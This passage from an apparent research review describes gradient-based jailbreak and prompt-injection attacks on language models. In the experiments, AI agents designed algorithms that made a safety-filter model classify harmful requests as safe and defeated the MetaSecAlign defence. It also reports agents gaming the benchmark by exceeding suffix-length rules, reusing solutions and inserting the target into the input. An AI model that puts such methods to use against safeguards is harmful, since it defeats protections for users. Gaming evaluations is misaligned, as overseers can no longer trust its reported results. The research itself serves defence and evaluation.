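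The attack splits the adversarial suffix into two parts, one aimed at the models that answer and the other at the decision modules. It optimises the parts alternately so that progress against one target doesn't undo progress against the other. An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients for the small models and the decision modules.

Across 33 cascades, the attack reduced accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token cost by up to 148.9%. These figures measure the whole attack, so they don't show how much of its strength comes from gradients and how much from targeting several modules together.

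### Were gradient attacks held back by engineering?

GCG improves considerably with better settings. In *Claudini*, an automatic search over GCG's settings lowered its mean loss on random tokens from 4.43 to 3.26, nearly matching the 3.23 achieved by the best of the 33 methods with default settings. Many published comparisons may therefore have tested a poorly tuned gradient attack.

AI agents went further by changing the algorithms themselves. Each agent could read the code and results of the existing methods. It wrote a new variant, ran it, and used the outcome to plan the next one. In one experiment, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that other systems can use as a filter. They tried to make it classify harmful requests as safe. On 40 requests the agents hadn't seen, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while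 the best algorithms from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%.

On the request used for development, the agents' two new algorithms reached higher losses (0.13 and 0.30) than existing methods (0.01 to 0.03). On unseen requests, their losses were 0.23 and 0.37, compared with 0.91 to 1.23 for existing methods. Comparing losses only on the original request would have missed this improvement.

#### Gradient attacks on MetaSecAlign

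The agents' algorithms also worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model that Nasr and colleagues had attacked with evolutionary search. The task was to make the model print a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best of the tuned existing methods succeeded on 82% of 50 instructions, and the best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50. The agents had developed these methods on other models, with random tokens as targets, and so hadn't tailored them to this defence.

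Token-level gradient attacks can therefore defeat a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions. The 100% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved, because getting a model to print one word is much easier than getting an agent to carry out a planted action.

The two approaches also use different kinds of resources. *Claudini* allowed $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations per attack, enough for about 70,000 forward passes of a model this size on a 100-token prompt. The successful evolutionary searches took a median of 37 queries, but each query ran an entire agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write the candidates.

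#### Where the improvement came from

The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, and *Claudini* found little that was fundamentally new in their methods apart from some ways to escape when a search gets stuck. The published ideas were essential. With all 33 methods available, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on Qwen2.5-7B during development, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. A better combination of known parts did much better with the same gradients, which suggests that much of the weakness of earlier gradient attacks came from engineering.

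The improvement didn't extend to every model. On Llama-2 7B, the two agent-designed algorithms with the best average results had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, compared with 4.15 for ordinary GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG. The agents had developed their algorithms partly on Llama-2, so the lack of progress isn't due to an unfamiliar target.

Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, put the target itself into the starting input, which was possible because the input had room for 15 tokens and the target was only ten tokens long. This shortcut gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets. The researchers excluded the result because they wanted better optimisers, but it shows that inputs with very low loss existed and that the other methods had failed to find them.

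Agents can also produce misleading improvements. After an agent in the filter experiment ran out of real ones, it began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random starting points, and reusing earlier solutions. These changes sharply reduced its loss on the development request but didn't help on unseen requests.

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by such agents. Its main experiments gave the agents white-box access and a loss based on exact tokens, so the results don't settle whether the agents would improve gradient attacks or black-box search more. A direct test would give agents the same budget to improve each kind of attack, then run both attacks on the same pipeline, with the same starting prompts and a judge that neither had used.
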